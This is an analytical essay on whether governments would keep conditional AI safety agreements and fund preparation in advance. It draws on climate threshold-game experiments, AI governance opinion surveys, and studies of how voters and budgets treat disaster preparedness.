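Governments can write a precise trigger into an AI treaty without knowing where the danger begins. Suppose they agree to hold back any model that scores above 60 on some test, while experts think the danger could begin anywhere from 50 to 100. A government whose developer has a model at 62 knows that releasing it would break the agreement, but also that the last two points add only a little to the risk. Fear of catastrophe may not stop it from allowing the release, so the other parties would have to penalize the breach. Barrett and Dannenberg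 reach the same conclusion about climate change and recommend measures like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

The temptation not to pay should be weaker if only two states matter, because each of two equal players bears half of the shared harm from its own decision, compared with a tenth when there are ten.

### A warning that arrives halfway through

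Players in the Magdeburg experiment faced the same uncertainty throughout. A conditional commitment assumes that the evidence will improve, and Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) built a game with improving evidence in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six and gave each person $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute. Players in a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

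In one treatment the threshold was $120. In the other three it could be anything from $0 to $240. Participants in two of these three received an unexpected warning before the sixth round, which narrowed the range to $84–156 in one treatment and $108–132 in the other.

Groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold, compared with 42 per cent when it could lie anywhere in the full range. The wide warning did not improve their chances (38 per cent). After the narrow warning, contributions rose sharply and the chance of success was 61 per cent. The increase in contributions was statistically significant, but the improvement in the chance of success was not. With ten groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

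Groups given the narrow warning were also surprisingly incautious. A group could make itself completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 per person, but only two of the ten groups did. The average contribution was about $124 per group, which left a 39 per cent chance of disaster that little more than another dollar from each person would have removed.

The result partly supports evidence conditions, because a good enough warning changed what people paid. But the game made it easy to catch up late. The six players could together contribute up to $120 in the last five rounds, so a group that had saved only $12 by the time of the warning could still reach $132. A government that starts training inspectors after the trigger may be unable to catch up. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate change, where a warning may come when few options are left except adapting to the damage.

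The groups that received no warning are more relevant to preparation. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players facing the full range would contribute about $11 per group over the whole game, but these groups contributed $101. They gave about as much as groups that knew the threshold in the first five rounds, and their contributions fell only later. So people will sometimes pay in advance against a danger when they don't know where the threshold lies, and pay far more than narrow self-interest would justify, but it seems to be harder to keep them paying.

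Two earlier experiments, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, bear on staged triggers and cost transfers. Milinski and colleagues gave groups an intermediate target to reach by the middle of the game. Contributions rose towards the halfway point, dropped, and then rose again, and the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. Tavoni and colleagues made three players rich and three poor by forcing the poor ones to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the rich paid nothing. When players then chose their contributions without announcing them in advance, the rich still paid much less. When players could announce their intended contributions, success became far more likely, because the rich signalled that they would make up for what the poor could not afford and the poor believed them. Players in both experiments knew the threshold. The rich and poor players also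 agreed about the danger, whereas a state that believes in the danger and a state that is sceptical of it do not.

Governments are unsure when the danger from AI might arrive as well as where it begins. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, left players unsure how long they had to reach the target. This made players more inclined to match what others gave, but also made contributions more polarised. If governments reacted the same way, an unknown deadline would mainly help those whose partners were already contributing.

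### Promises that depend on other players

Players in these games can break their pledges without penalty. The economists Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler studied binding promises that players can make conditional on what others do. In their mechanism, a player offers to contribute if enough others do. A computer collects the offers and, among the outcomes that satisfy all of them, picks the one with the most contributions.

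In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) tested conditional promises on 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a project that paid 6 points to every member of the group. A player who contributes alone loses 4 points, but if all five contribute, each ends the round with 30 points instead of 10. A player who offers to contribute only if the other four do can't lose points, because they either keep their 10 or get 30. If everyone makes that offer, everyone contributes.

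Groups using conditional offers contributed significantly more than groups in which each player simply chose whether to give. The gap appeared mainly in the last ten rounds, and voluntary contributions usually decline as such games go on. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, attribute the conditional offer's effectiveness to its lack of risk. In theory, players who avoid offers that could leave them worse off should reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, study the general case, which allows contributions between all and nothing.

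In half of Reischmann's design, each player had a 20 per cent chance of getting no value from the project, and nobody knew which of the others were in that position. Such a player resembles a government that sees no danger. Conditional offers still raised contributions without persuading the players who had nothing to gain, because the mechanism lets the rest go ahead without them.

It also tolerates a holdout who gains. If four players each insist on three partners and the fifth refuses, the four contribute and get 24 points each, while the fifth gets 34. None of the four can do better by leaving, because the arrangement would collapse and every player would get 10 points. This outcome is good for a shared fund, but not for a danger that a single uncontrolled model could cause.

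These offers are pure reciprocity conditions that a computer verifies and enforces. They show that people will use such promises when they can rely on them. States have no computer to verify and enforce their promises, and they rarely get 20 attempts at the same treaty.

### When the benefit goes to somebody else

Politicians who pay for preparation may be out of office before anyone needs it. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, varied when a successful group received its reward. Some groups would be paid the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, Time magazine explained, the researchers would use the money to plant oak trees, which would almost entirely benefit future generations. All 11 groups in the oak-tree condition missed the target, although one came close with €116, according to Edge's *Delayed Gratification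 Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*. The seven-week delay did less harm.

Jochem Marotzke, one of the researchers, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection works only if the people who make the effort also get a material benefit soon, such as exports of climate-friendly technology. That favours AI preparation that a government would want anyway. How far the oak-tree result applies to AI depends on when a government expects dangerous models. A government that expects them in 30 years, if ever, is in the position of the tree planters, but if it expects them within its own term, it is protecting itself.

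*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports a way to make people provide for their successors. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If their total was no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next five players. Otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Most players (68 per cent) took no more than their fair share of 10, but a greedy minority usually pushed the total above 50. Only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second group still had a pool, and none had one by the fourth group.

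The researchers then had each group vote, and gave every player the median amount proposed. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Voting let a majority restrain greedy players, and those willing to hold back no longer had to fear that others would take advantage. When the vote bound only three of the five players, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 per cent under partial voting.

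Voting also helps when the threshold is uncertain. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some groups only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. The share of these groups that left enough for the pool to refill was 23.1 per cent without a vote and 84.6 per cent with one. Part of this success was luck, because the true limit was always 40, so a group that took exactly 40 succeeded even though its members couldn't rule out a limit of 30.

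Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg, Balmford and colleagues did not find that uncertainty made matters significantly worse. They suggest that groups without a vote were already doing too badly to do much worse.

These results are encouraging about what a country can do at home, where a parliament can impose a majority's decision on a reluctant minority. They are discouraging about agreements between countries, because no median vote binds the United States or China, and an agreement that binds only those willing to sign looks more like the partial vote. A rule of unanimous consent would be closer to diplomacy. *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014) tested a binding unanimous vote with an uncertain threshold and found that it produced significantly higher contributions than individual giving. However, the players did not have to agree on whether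 the danger was real, because the experimenters had told them it was.

### Unlikely losses and insurance

When a loss is very unlikely, people differ widely in what they will pay to avoid it. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey auctioned insurance against such losses in the early 1990s and found two groups of bidders. Some bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Few bids were close to the expected loss.

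Experimenters disagree about which tendency dominates. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people would rather insure against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones with the same average loss, and inferred that people ignore a risk whose probability seems too low to worry about. But in a 2009 experiment designed to remove flaws in the earlier ones, Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout found that participants bought more insurance as the loss became less likely and correspondingly larger.

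In the worked example, a government's estimate of the danger may therefore be a poor guide to what it will spend. If two governments both put the probability at 2 per cent, one might treat it as zero and refuse even a cheap precaution, while the other dwells on the catastrophe and pays willingly. A finance ministry that calculates average losses should be less prone to either error than a person bidding in a laboratory, but the politicians who instruct it may not be.

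### From students to states

None of these games was about AI, but that matters less than it might, because the incentives are the same whatever the chips represent, and the Magdeburg instructions did not mention climate change either. The small stakes are a more obvious problem. A player in Magdeburg could lose at most €15 to the catastrophe, and Balmford and colleagues paid a bonus of at most $1. They cite research in which the size of the stakes had little effect on behaviour, but no such research covers stakes on the scale of a national budget.

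States can also do things that most of these players could not, such as punish a defector or protect a reputation. According to Edge's account of the oak-tree experiment, the anonymous groups probably cooperated less for that reason. But a government answers to voters who may resent paying more than foreigners do. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a game in which 18 players formed six "countries" of three. Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation can get worse when elected representatives decide for their groups, as in a later experiment by Milinski and colleagues.

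Because the researchers assigned groups to treatments and changed one rule at a time, they can say with some confidence that uncertainty about the threshold made the Magdeburg groups stop paying. But the games can't show how narrow the uncertainty about AI would have to be before two governments started paying.

These games reveal very little about scepticism, because in all of them the experimenter announced the risk and the players had every reason to believe it. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, found that communication helped cooperative players persevere but did not change how free riders behaved. It suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. But its free riders knew the rules and the danger and preferred to let others pay, whereas the sceptics who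 matter for AI doubt the danger itself. A closer test would give half the players private grounds to think the loss was imaginary, let everyone sign a conditional promise, and then ask for money before anyone learned who was right.

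## Surveys and survey experiments on AI agreements and on preparation

The players in those games had to accept that the danger was real, whereas survey respondents have formed their own views of AI, and some think the danger is exaggerated. The respondents are members of the public rather than governments, but a democratic government that promised to hold back its best models, or paid for inspectors years ahead, would have to defend the decision to voters.

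### Safety, innovation and international rules

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals whose features a computer varies at random. For example, one AI rule might come from a government and aim at safety, while the other comes from technology firms and aims at innovation. It is hard to tell from a single choice which feature mattered, because several differ at once. Over thousands of choices the other features average out, so the difference in how often people pick government-made and company-made rules measures how much they care who makes the rule.

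Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, be written by either governments or technology firms, and apply either nationally or internationally.

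People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of the pairs. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60 per cent of the time. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

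Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This difference is not visible in the averages, and it is a problem for anyone hoping for an agreement between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also too weak to rule out chance. Across the whole sample, however, people favoured international rules most strongly for warfare, where another country's AI most obviously affects them.

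Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who thought it a risk preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found its consequences unpredictable. Doubt about the danger therefore seems to weaken demand for safety rules among voters, as one would expect among governments too. Left-right ideology made no difference. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Politicians and officials mostly come from that group, so the public's answers may be a poor guide to their views.

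### Attitudes to the rival

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 American adults, 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22 per cent thought it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54 per cent against 34). Twelve per cent of all respondents believed that the United States was ahead of China, 36 per cent believed that China was ahead, and a third were unsure.

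People who think they are behind might welcome a limit that also stops their rival, or they might fear that it would preserve the rival's lead. Pew did not ask about agreements, so its figures don't show which reaction is more common.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April a majority of 2,702 registered American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. A year earlier, the same polling company, Change Research, had found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead. Voters evidently want both but choose safety when they have to choose. Their governments, however, have usually told them that strict rules are the danger.

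The rules in that question were American and required nothing of China in return. A mutual agreement would also require Americans to believe what China reported about its models. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li 2026) used parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation trusted all of these actors more, including the rival government.

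Li's result fits badly with any scheme in which each state certifies its own models and the other accepts that certification. It is more compatible with certification by a third party. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust to oversee the most powerful AI. The options were the US government, another country's government, a company, a joint venture between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or nobody. Respondents favoured multinational and public-private partnerships, although they had also said that American dominance in AI was very important and had viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably.

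That is encouraging, but "multinational partnership" is vague. Some respondents who picked it may have imagined a partnership that included Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. A body of allies would do little to reassure Beijing, and Chinese officials would see it as one of the closed circles they already complain about.

### What the wording does

The size of the majority for AI rules depends a good deal on which alternatives a poll offers. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely American voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 per cent for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute advocates regulation of advanced AI, so it had an interest in finding a majority and in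 choosing wording that would produce one, though it published the low figure as well as the high one.

Support for a ban varied even more:

| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful AI | 21% |
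| Local data centre with safeguards | 47% | Ban on the data centre | 38% |

Most voters would choose a ban on more powerful AI over doing nothing, but only about a fifth would choose it over standards. The data-centre question shows the same effect, and it worded the ban identically in both versions. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent wanted a ban, 19 points more than when the alternative came with safeguards. The same poll could therefore produce a headline that most Americans want to ban more powerful AI and another that most reject a ban.

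Pollsters could also offer a conditional commitment as an option, which might draw people away from a ban as well as from no regulation. None of these surveys did so, and none compared an AI obligation that starts when agreed evidence appears with one that starts at once. They therefore don't show whether such a condition makes an AI agreement more popular.

One item in the poll comes close to describing a conditional commitment, since it involves a limit that would be lifted once a condition was met. The AI Policy Institute asked whether companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it is controllable, and 82 per cent agreed. Only 21 per cent chose an outright ban in another item, but the gap doesn't show how much the condition adds to support, because the items also differed in other ways. The ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems, a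 much wider category, and respondents could choose mandatory standards instead, whereas the conditional item only asked whether they agreed.

Adding one feature to Lundgren and Tallberg's design would allow a proper test. The obligation would begin either on signing or when a model passes a named test of dangerous ability. Researchers could also vary who runs the test and how much the government would have to spend beforehand. In the earlier worked example, the sceptic signed only because of the condition, whereas the believer would have signed either way. If voters respond similarly, the condition should win over mainly those who doubt that AI is dangerous, and adding a preparation budget should lose some of them again. Researchers already ask people how risky they think AI is, so they could check both predictions.

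### Whether people wait for other countries

Survey research on reciprocity conditions goes back much further, though nearly all of it concerns climate change. Governments in climate talks often say they will cut emissions only if others do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked whether those governments' citizens feel the same way, and found that they mostly don't.

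In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible against climate change even if others did less, and 21 per cent wanted to do just as much as other countries. A World Bank survey of 16 countries, many of them poorer, worded the question differently and found that 86 per cent favoured action whether or not other countries reached a deal in Copenhagen. Results were similar in American surveys that named China, India and Brazil. Around 80 per cent wanted the United States to cut emissions regardless, and 9 per cent wanted cuts only if both industrial and developing countries made them.

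Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what their country should do if the rest of the world used more or less fossil fuel. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries did not change their use, 64 if they made small cuts and more than 70 if they made large ones. It did not fall if others used more. A few people then wanted the United States to do less too, but about as many wanted it to do more to compensate. The sample came from an online marketplace for small jobs and contained twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was much the same in both parties.

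This undermines the threat in a reciprocity condition. A state that says "we will stop if you stop" is also warning that it will carry on if the other does, and most of these respondents would not have wanted their government to do so. Asked about a country that had gone back on its word and greatly increased its use of fossil fuels, 3 per cent wanted the United States to burn more in response, while 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade. The latter figure rose to 51 per cent if the country had signed a treaty instead of just announcing its intention. People's view of a fair punishment therefore depended partly on whether the country had signed, which gives some support to the trade penalties that Barrett and Dannenberg recommended after their experiments.

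Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, seem at first to contradict this. In their conjoint experiment with about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, respondents strongly preferred agreements with more members. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that support rose by about 15 percentage points when an agreement had 80 countries instead of 20. It fell by 10 points when the cost to households doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income. Independent monitoring and penalties for missing targets also raised support. In the United States, a better design raised support from 29 to 47 per cent.

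However, Bechtel and Scheve's respondents had to choose between two agreements, so those who preferred a wide agreement would not necessarily have rejected a narrow one. Reciprocity does seem to explain part of the preference for wide agreements. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), an earlier version of the study, found that people who matched other players' contributions more closely in a cost-sharing game cared more about the number of members.

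In a later experiment, reported in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) told some of their 6,000 French, German and British respondents that their country would introduce a carbon tax, and told others that other major economies would do so too. Support was 53 per cent in the first group and 59 per cent in the second. Among people who had read that the tax would prevent most of the damage from climate change, other countries' participation raised support from 57 to 62 per cent. It made almost no difference among those who had read that the tax would prevent only a little of the damage.

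If the carbon tax result also holds for AI safety rules, a rival country's promise to adopt them will mostly reassure people who already think the rules worthwhile. A voter who thinks AI poses no danger will think the rules achieve nothing, however many countries adopt them.

Participants in all these studies learn what other countries do. A conditional commitment is a promise to act if others do, which may impress them less. For example, in 2010 the European Union offered to raise its target for cutting emissions from 20 to 30 per cent if other countries also acted. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested such offers on more than 10,000 people in countries with high emissions, including the United States, China and India.

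A foreign country's conditional pledge did not make people want larger emissions cuts at home. An unconditional pledge did, but only slightly, and only if it went beyond what the respondent already wanted. Poorer countries that made their pledges conditional on receiving money usually lost support, unless they also promised a lot unconditionally. Aklin and colleagues suggest that the public sees a condition as a sign that the country is not serious. People mostly wanted their own government to attach conditions only to the last part of an ambitious pledge, after it had promised to do its share of preventing dangerous warming.

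The conditions in that study concerned other countries' behaviour or payments, not evidence. People might judge a condition based on evidence more favourably, since waiting for a test result is easier to defend than waiting for a rival to go first, or they might see it as another excuse. But Aklin and colleagues' result suggests that a government that wants its AI promise to impress foreigners should do something costly straight away. Preparation such as paying for inspectors before the condition is met would qualify, because it is hard to mistake for an empty gesture.

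There is another reason to doubt how far the climate evidence applies to AI. A country that cuts its emissions alone loses some money but doesn't give its rival a weapon, whereas if the United States alone held back a powerful model, China might get one first. Swartz found a majority for stricter rules, but the question mentioned losing "the lead", which is milder than losing a war, so the result doesn't prove that voters would accept that risk.

 

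### Paying for preparation

None of the AI surveys asked people to pay for preparation, so the closest evidence is about preparing for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. Nobody doubts that these disasters happen, so people should be more willing to pay to prepare for them than for AI.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide a $100 million budget between preparing for disasters and relief afterwards. The median person gave 48 per cent to preparation. Living through a disaster did not predict how much people gave, whether it was measured by their own accounts of evacuations, injuries and losses or by records of the damage and injuries in their counties. People who expected their county to suffer in future did not give more to preparation either.

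A fixed budget could hide some of the effect of experience, since a flood victim may want more money for both relief and preparation. But Bechtel and Mannino also asked about a dam that would reduce flood damage and didn't compete with relief for money, and having lived through a disaster made no difference to support for it either. This counts against the hope that a serious AI incident would make the public more willing to pay for preparation. Scholefield and colleagues may be right that people respond only to concrete harm, but people could respond by demanding compensation or punishment rather than inspectors.

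Patience predicted the answers better. The most patient respondents gave about $2 million more to preparation than the least patient did, and their support for the dam was more than six points higher on a 100-point scale.

Information also raised spending on preparation. Bechtel and Mannino told one group that, according to experts, better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparation about $5 million more than the average of $44 million among people who weren't told this. The effect was larger among people less willing to pay for environmental protection ($7.6 million) than among the more willing ($3.1 million). Still, people who had read that preparation could prevent 93 per cent of the damage spent half the money on relief. An equivalent claim about AI would rest on forecasts alone, with no past disaster to check it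 against.

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews have studied why citizens discount benefits that arrive later. Bechtel and Mannino draw two explanations from that work besides impatience. The further away a benefit is, the less sure people are that it will come at all. And even if a policy would work, people may not trust officials to carry it out over many years. A government could reduce this distrust by giving the money to an agency people trust, but that wouldn't make anyone less impatient. Preparation for AI raises both doubts, because the danger may never arrive and most of the agencies that would deal with it are new or don't yet exist.

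Distrust may matter less than this implies. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent would put relief first. Strong majorities of Republicans, of people with little trust in government and of people who saw no need to rely on experts also put prevention first. Few found the risk of waste or corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief. Gilens and colleagues also see Bechtel and Mannino's 48 per cent as encouraging, because American governments spend a far smaller share on preparation.

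In a study published in 2022, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people what their state spent on disasters and what disasters had cost it. Gilens and colleagues report that, on average, participants wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, figures for past losses could persuade voters to support preparedness without any estimate of future losses. An AI safety agency could not make its case this way because it has no such figures.

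The two groups of researchers disagree mainly about what to compare the answers with. The figure of 48 per cent looks low compared with what preparation could save, but high compared with current budgets. For AI, the comparison with current budgets is more useful, because the question is whether voters would tolerate more spending than there is now. These surveys suggest that they might, at least for dangers they recognise, but that support can fade. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, after the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, support for more prevention spending had dropped by 6.6 points on a hundred-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief did.

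### Why the answers are cheap

People who tell a pollster that the government should spend more on preparation don't pay more tax or lose public services as a result. Their answers have almost no chance of changing policy, so they have little reason to think hard about the price and some reason to give the answer that sounds responsible. A state that signs a conditional commitment but hires no inspectors is similarly expressing support without paying for it.

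People answer differently when a survey mentions a price. In a second experiment by Bechtel and colleagues, support for climate policies fell by 17 percentage points when the monthly cost to an average household rose from $53 to $213 in the United States and by similar amounts in the European countries. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose safety over innovation without learning what either would cost them, so the 12-point gap shows which aim people prefer, but not how much growth they would give up or how much tax they would pay for it.

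Gilens and colleagues tried harder than most to make people consider the cost. They described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, and another who had refused to do so. Spending on prevention increased the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for spending on relief. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending, and 30 per cent brought up prevention. So people probably weren't supporting prevention just to be polite to the interviewer.

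But the governor and the taxes in the survey were hypothetical. The survey also told respondents how much the governor had spent, which voters seldom know about prevention, and studies of real elections have found that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Gilens and colleagues could find only one statewide poll on disaster preparation to compare with an actual vote, on a Californian flood-prevention measure in 2006. About 60 per cent of likely voters supported the measure in the poll and 64 per cent voted for it, but it concerned levees for rivers that Californians knew could flood.

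## Elections, budgets and emergency funds: the record of paying in advance

Politicians have seldom won votes by paying for preparation, even though surveys make it look popular. In the best-known study of the question, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Gilens and his co-authors designed their surveys partly to challenge that result.

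### What voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra compared county votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. In their study, relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

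Healy and Malhotra measured changes within each county, because comparing different counties would be misleading when some flood more often than others and some always vote Republican. They removed the national swing and allowed for disaster damage and the previous vote. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. At the average rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

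Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one, since the top of its 95 per cent range was about a seventh of the effect of spending the same amount on relief.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters don't reward preparedness spending. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one term, which suggests they weren't simply crediting the wrong president for slow ones. Bigger projects, which are easier to notice, won no votes either. The best clue was that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid local governments to clear debris. The data can't show whether voters would reward preparation that benefited them personally, because almost all preparedness spending goes on things that people share, as spending on inspectors and tests for AI would.

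Relief doesn't always win votes. The Republicans lost heavily in the two national elections after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, although the federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief. But voters usually rewarded relief, and politicians shifted spending towards it. For each dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 one, even counting new grants to firefighters that mostly concerned terrorism. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that one reason for the shift was that critics had concentrated on the government's failures to help victims after the big disasters of 1989 to 1992.

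### Where the $15 comes from

The often-repeated estimate that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 comes from the same study. Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, and found that 1 per cent more spending was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Nationally, 1 per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million and 0.105 per cent of the damage in an average cycle was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in a single cycle.

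A levee lasts longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it wears out at 6 per cent a year and that money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, so each cycle's saving is worth about two-thirds of the previous one's. The savings from all future cycles add up to about $15.

The true figure could be much lower or higher, since the statistical margin on the 0.105 per cent alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects. Governments tend to begin with the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would probably save less, though even $3 would be a good return.

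### Why votes and surveys point different ways

Gilens and colleagues argue that Healy and Malhotra measured what voters rewarded, not what they wanted. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, but voters seldom hear about prevention unless someone tells them about it, as in the survey about the governor. Healy and Malhotra could not test this explanation because they had no data on news coverage.

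Ballot measures remove the problem because voters can see what they would be paying for. Gilens and colleagues found 12 state measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. With only 11 cases, that gap is less than one measure. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, and supporters of California's 2006 flood measure cited Hurricane Katrina in their ballot argument. Still, preparation did no worse than other proposals, and two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County backed the California measure although most of the money would go elsewhere.

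The two sets of findings are compatible if voters want preparation but don't notice who provides it. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, thinks officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). That seems right for officials who can put the spending on the ballot or make the work visible. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in those counties than elsewhere. But FEMA chose the communities, so something else about them may explain the difference.

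Keeping voters interested is harder. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, which exaggerates the fall, but urgency had also faded after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the city's levees after that storm and planned to finish in 1978, but by the time Katrina arrived it had postponed completion to 2008. An AI inspectorate that took three years to build would have to survive a similar loss of interest, possibly without a disaster to prompt the work.

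### Suspicion of the people who ask for the money

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains underspending on prevention without assuming that voters are short-sighted. In its model, politicians know their own motives but voters do not. A politician who asks for money to prevent a disaster may want to protect the public or to benefit friends who build levees. As a result, fully rational voters can re-elect politicians at very high rates and punish anyone who spends more on prevention, even when they are certain that politicians spend too little on it.

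Suppose, for illustration, that one politician in ten profits from levee contracts and always builds a levee. The honest ones build only when they are privately advised that a levee is worthwhile, which happens a fifth of the time. A voter who sees a levee going up should then raise the chance that the politician is dishonest from 10 per cent to 36. An honest politician who wants to be re-elected may therefore decide not to build a levee that is needed. Relief after a flood arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the damage.

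Respondents in the survey by Gilens and colleagues mostly dismissed waste and corruption as a reason to prefer relief, but people can approve of prevention in general and still distrust the official who proposes it. AI leaves more room for distrust because most of the evidence is inside companies that may gain or lose from the policy. A public trigger, judged by someone voters trust, would help an honest government justify what it spends after the trigger is met, but inspectors need money before then. An earlier, weaker trigger might justify some of that earlier spending.

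### What advance preparation could be worth

The case for paying in advance is easier to calculate for pandemics than for AI. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate that building spare vaccine factories and stocking their supply chains would yield a net gain of about $504 billion, compared with waiting for a pandemic before building as fast as possible. The programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would let the world vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months of a new virus.

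Most of that gain comes from reaching the 70 per cent about seven months sooner. The programme also saves $32 billion during the pandemic, when everyone is trying to buy the same equipment and prices are high. To be cautious, Glennerster and colleagues counted benefits only up to the next serious pandemic, although the factories might outlast it.

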